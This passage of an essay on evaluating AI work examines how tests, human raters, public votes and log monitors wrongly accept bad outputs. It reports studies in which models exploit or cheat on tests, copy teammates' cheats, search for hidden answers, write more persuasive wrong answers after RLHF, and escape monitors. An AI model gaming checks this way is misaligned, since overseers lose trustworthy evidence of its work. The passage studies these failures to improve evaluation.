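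Payment would still be an imperfect check on quality. The firm might reject a good video because it had cancelled the campaign, or pay for one and find out months later that it uses a song without permission. Refund requests, repeat orders and the hours spent on corrections would be as informative as the first payment. To compare models, the researchers would also have to assign them to jobs at random. Otherwise, the model that got the easiest clients would earn the most.

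## What happens when models optimise for the verdict

Evaluators measure a verifier's error rates on the outputs of particular models, so those rates can go out of date even if the verifier stays the same. One reason is that developers train new models with the same kinds of verifier. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever passed. Under the two hidden tests for the day-counting function, a patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year earns the same reward as one that follows the full calendar rule. Training on such tests therefore reinforces wrongly accepted work along with correct work.

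Weak tests let some wrong work through by accident. In reward hacking, a model scores well on the verifier without doing the intended task. Reward hacking raises the share of bad outputs that pass, so a rising score can mean that the model has become better at the task, better at satisfying the verifier, or both.

A verifier can also go out of date without anyone training against it. The Center for AI Safety's model judge passed at most about 3% of the bad freelance work from older agents but at least 11% of the bad work from Claude Opus 4.8, because the newer model's faults were harder to see.

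### Choosing the best of many attempts

Selecting among a model's attempts can have a similar effect without any retraining. Suppose the car-hire firm has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones. An agent's patch is correct 80% of the time on an easy bug and 2% of the time on a hard one. The tests pass every correct patch and 10% of the wrong ones. For each bug, the firm keeps the patch with the best test result, which means any patch that passes:

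| Attempts per bug | Bugs with a passing patch | Correctly fixed | Wrongly accepted | Wrong share of the winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 | 41 | 6 | 13% |
| 10 | 86 | 55 | 31 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 57 | 43 | 43% |

The tests are equally lenient in every row. But the easy bugs soon have a passing patch, so most of the extra attempts go to the hard ones, where an attempt is about five times as likely to produce a wrong patch that passes as a correct one. Going from one attempt to ten adds 39 points to the score but only 14 correct fixes. The example assumes that attempts are independent. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where an answer that passes only after many failures is more likely to be wrong.

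Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. They used the original tests to select solutions and a much larger set to check them. The weaker a model was, the more of its passing solutions were wrong. Some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers penalised wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between a model's accuracy and its false acceptances on three code benchmarks.

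Stronger models should therefore have this problem less often on any fixed set of tasks. But people give stronger models harder tasks, so there may always be some bugs for which a model is more likely to write a wrong patch that happens to pass than a correct one.

Adding tests helps only if the new tests catch mistakes that the existing ones miss. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks that contained a false premise. A language model wrote the tests used to choose among 64 solutions. More tests didn't reliably prevent wrong choices, because the new tests were based on the same false premise.

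### How often models exploit tests

On an ordinary benchmark, a pass obtained by exploiting the tests looks like any other pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made such passes countable by changing the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the task description. They told the models to follow the description, so an honest model would score zero. GPT-5's results varied enormously with the type of task and the instructions:

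| Tasks | Condition | GPT-5's rate of exploiting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| From SWE-bench | One test expects a wrong result | 76% |
| From SWE-bench | Tests contradict each other | 54% |
| From SWE-bench | The same, with looser instructions | 66% |
| From SWE-bench | The same, with an option to flag a faulty task | 9% |
| From LiveCodeBench, a set of short problems | One test expects a wrong result | 2.9% |
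| From LiveCodeBench | Tests contradict each other, strict instructions | 1% |
| From LiveCodeBench | The same, with loose instructions | 92% |

The option to flag a faulty task also reduced the rate for OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates measure how often models exploit the tests when they have no honest way to pass, so they don't mean that 76% of GPT-5's passes on the real SWE-bench were exploits. The agents could also read and edit the tests, which SWE-bench doesn't allow. Hiding the tests reduced successful exploits to nearly zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks.

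*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks that a model can complete honestly, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent sees tests of individual features, and hidden tests check whether those features work together, as the specification requires. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs, and searching longer for a better solution didn't reliably close it. Codex had a larger gap when it kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests than when it used other search methods, although OpenCode, another coding agent, did comparatively well with that method.

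Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. They did find deliberate exploits, but an honest programmer can also contribute to the gap by writing two features that work separately and fail together. The gap is better evidence of how much visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat.

Most such measurements test one agent at a time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench under a rule against cheating on the tests. Among agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

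In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to follow, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Models differed in how strongly they reacted to one accepted cheat in the record. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases.

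Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better when they came early. When the record contained one cheater's unlabelled work, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In a separate experiment where the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

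Whether the habit lasts is less clear. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second.

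About four fifths of Vaid's agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna, and no correct solution could pass the tests. The 94% rate is therefore not an estimate for ordinary teamwork, but it does mean that a low rate for an agent working alone is weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a team.

### When people give the verdict

Human approval can also become a training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. If people tend to approve of wrong answers that sound confident, the first model may learn to produce them.

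Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. The researchers knew which outputs were wrong and counted how often people accepted them:

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
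|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly increased the share of correct outputs. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. After training, the model's wrong answers came with more coherent arguments, and its wrong programs were harder to read.

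A later attempt to replicate part of the study casts doubt on the explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model that predicted ratings received none of the text, so it could reward correct answers only by chance.

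Chandna and colleagues retrained the general-preference version with the full texts and a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. With the newer model and the shortened texts, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the predicted ratings rose. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions.

The critique doesn't dispute that evaluators in the original study accepted more wrong answers. But the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly, so training could improve little except its persuasiveness. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how much ordinary training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

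### Length and formatting in public votes

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS, which ran the site, reports in *Does style matter?* (2024) that the model ranking changed when it adjusted for the answers' length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the adjustment that also accounts for emoji and emotional tone.

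*SciArena* (2025) compares how heavily answer length weighs in votes on four such sites. The weight was 0.33 on Search Arena, 0.27 on Vision Arena, 0.25 on Chatbot Arena and 0.141 on SciArena, which puts answers about scientific papers into a common format before the vote. At a weight of 0.25, a one-unit advantage in length is worth about 43 Elo points, so between two otherwise equal models, the longer answer would win about 56% of the time. This small advantage could easily change the order of two closely ranked models.

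*What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site. Bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links with winning after adjustment for other features of presentation. Search Arena's users favoured answers with citations even when the citations didn't support the claims beside them, although SciArena's users clearly preferred answers whose citations did.

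These links don't prove that voters were fooled. A longer answer may contain more of what the reader wanted, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) cautions that a positive tone may go together with quality. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length influenced people's ratings more than any of the priorities a survey had asked them about. But 32% of participants praised detail in their comments and 12% brevity, so some of that influence reflects what people want. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that experts agreed with users' votes 68% of the time on a small sample, where chance would give 50%.

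Replacing the voters with a model doesn't remove the problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of answers that differed in a surface feature to test models trained to predict human preferences. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

Developers can also choose the variant that voters rate highest, without training on votes. The programmer Simon Willison quotes researchers who learned that a few companies had been testing several variants privately on Chatbot Arena. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each rating has a standard error of five points, the highest rating will on average be about eight points too high by chance alone.

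### What tests leave out and what people miss

Automated tests apply the same checks to every patch, but they cover only what someone thought to specify. Human evaluators can object to any fault they notice in the time they have. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index, for instance, had only minutes to judge work that had often taken people many hours. More time would help them find more faults, but running the same tests for longer would not.

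Once somebody finds a gap in the automated tests, they can add a test and rerun every old patch. But a convincing mistake that a human reviewer has approved can stay hidden until somebody reviews the work again with more time or knowledge.

Using both tests and human review should catch more errors, provided they don't miss the same ones. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, they largely missed the same ones. The researchers had trained the model to pass simple tests, and the human evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The wrong programs the model learned to write often passed the evaluators' tests too, even though it had never seen them.

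The evidence of failure is stronger for automated tests than for human approval. Several studies have counted cases where recent models deliberately exploited tests. The most direct experiment on human approval used small models and a faulty training set-up, and the voting data show only correlations.

### Reading the record of a run

One remedy is to check how an agent reached its result by examining its log, which records its instructions, actions and tool replies, and often its written reasoning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, collected logs from 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and used language models to search some of them for suspicious behaviour. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the stored answer. Some agents booking flights charged the wrong credit card. The logs also showed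 that one scaffold for τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark, so the researchers discarded that scaffold's results.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, an overlapping group (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied the airline part of τ-bench in more detail. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty because of ambiguous instructions, conflicts with the airline's policy, or errors in the database or grading. Without those tasks, agents' average chance of succeeding five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

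The two averages imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so removing that half of the benchmark was bound to nearly double the score. The researchers also began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, which can turn up hard but fair tasks as well as faulty ones. The case for removing the tasks therefore depends on the manual check of each one, not on how much the score rose.

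GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but in the same logs, simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy.

An unexpected shortcut is sometimes a sign of skill, as when Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate loophole that helped a customer. But a benchmark is supposed to predict future work, so it matters how a model got its result. A success that depends on a flaw in the grader won't carry over to a job without that flaw. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend checking whether suspicious behaviour occurs mainly in successful runs. If nearly all of it is in failed runs, it hasn't raised the score much.

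A more serious difficulty is that people can't read thousands of long logs, so models review most of them. When Zhong and colleagues tested models as monitors, the models detected 86% to 89% of the exploits on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. A monitor's report of no exploits is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Outsiders often can't check the logs themselves, because developers may withhold them to protect trade secrets or private tasks.

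### Private tasks and deliberate attempts to pass bad work

Keeping tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers (contamination), but it doesn't stop the model from looking for them. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested searched for answers to unseen tasks, mostly the hardest ones, even though there were none to find.

Private tests also lose some of their value each time a developer uses their results to choose between versions of a model. A final set of tests that nobody uses for selection avoids this. In the example with 100 bugs, ten attempts per bug left 55 correct winners and 31 wrong ones. If a new set of tests also passed 10% of wrong patches, but its errors were independent of the old set's, about 3 of the 31 would pass, and the wrong share would fall from 36% to about 5%. If the new tests missed the same errors as the old ones, most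 of the 31 would pass again.

People can also look for weaknesses before a benchmark is released. FrontierCode does this by trying to get bad solutions past its own rubrics. This is especially useful before developers start training on a verifier, because it can remove a flaw before a model learns to depend on it. But a model in training may make thousands of attempts, far more than a person would. Benchmark designers would therefore need to repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, preferably using the strongest available model as one of the attackers.

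The same kind of check could work for human evaluators. The organisers of a freelance benchmark could mix polished but faulty videos and floor plans with the real submissions, without telling the evaluators which were faulty. If the evaluators spent their usual time on each one, the share of faulty submissions they accepted would directly estimate the false acceptance rate for that kind of fault.
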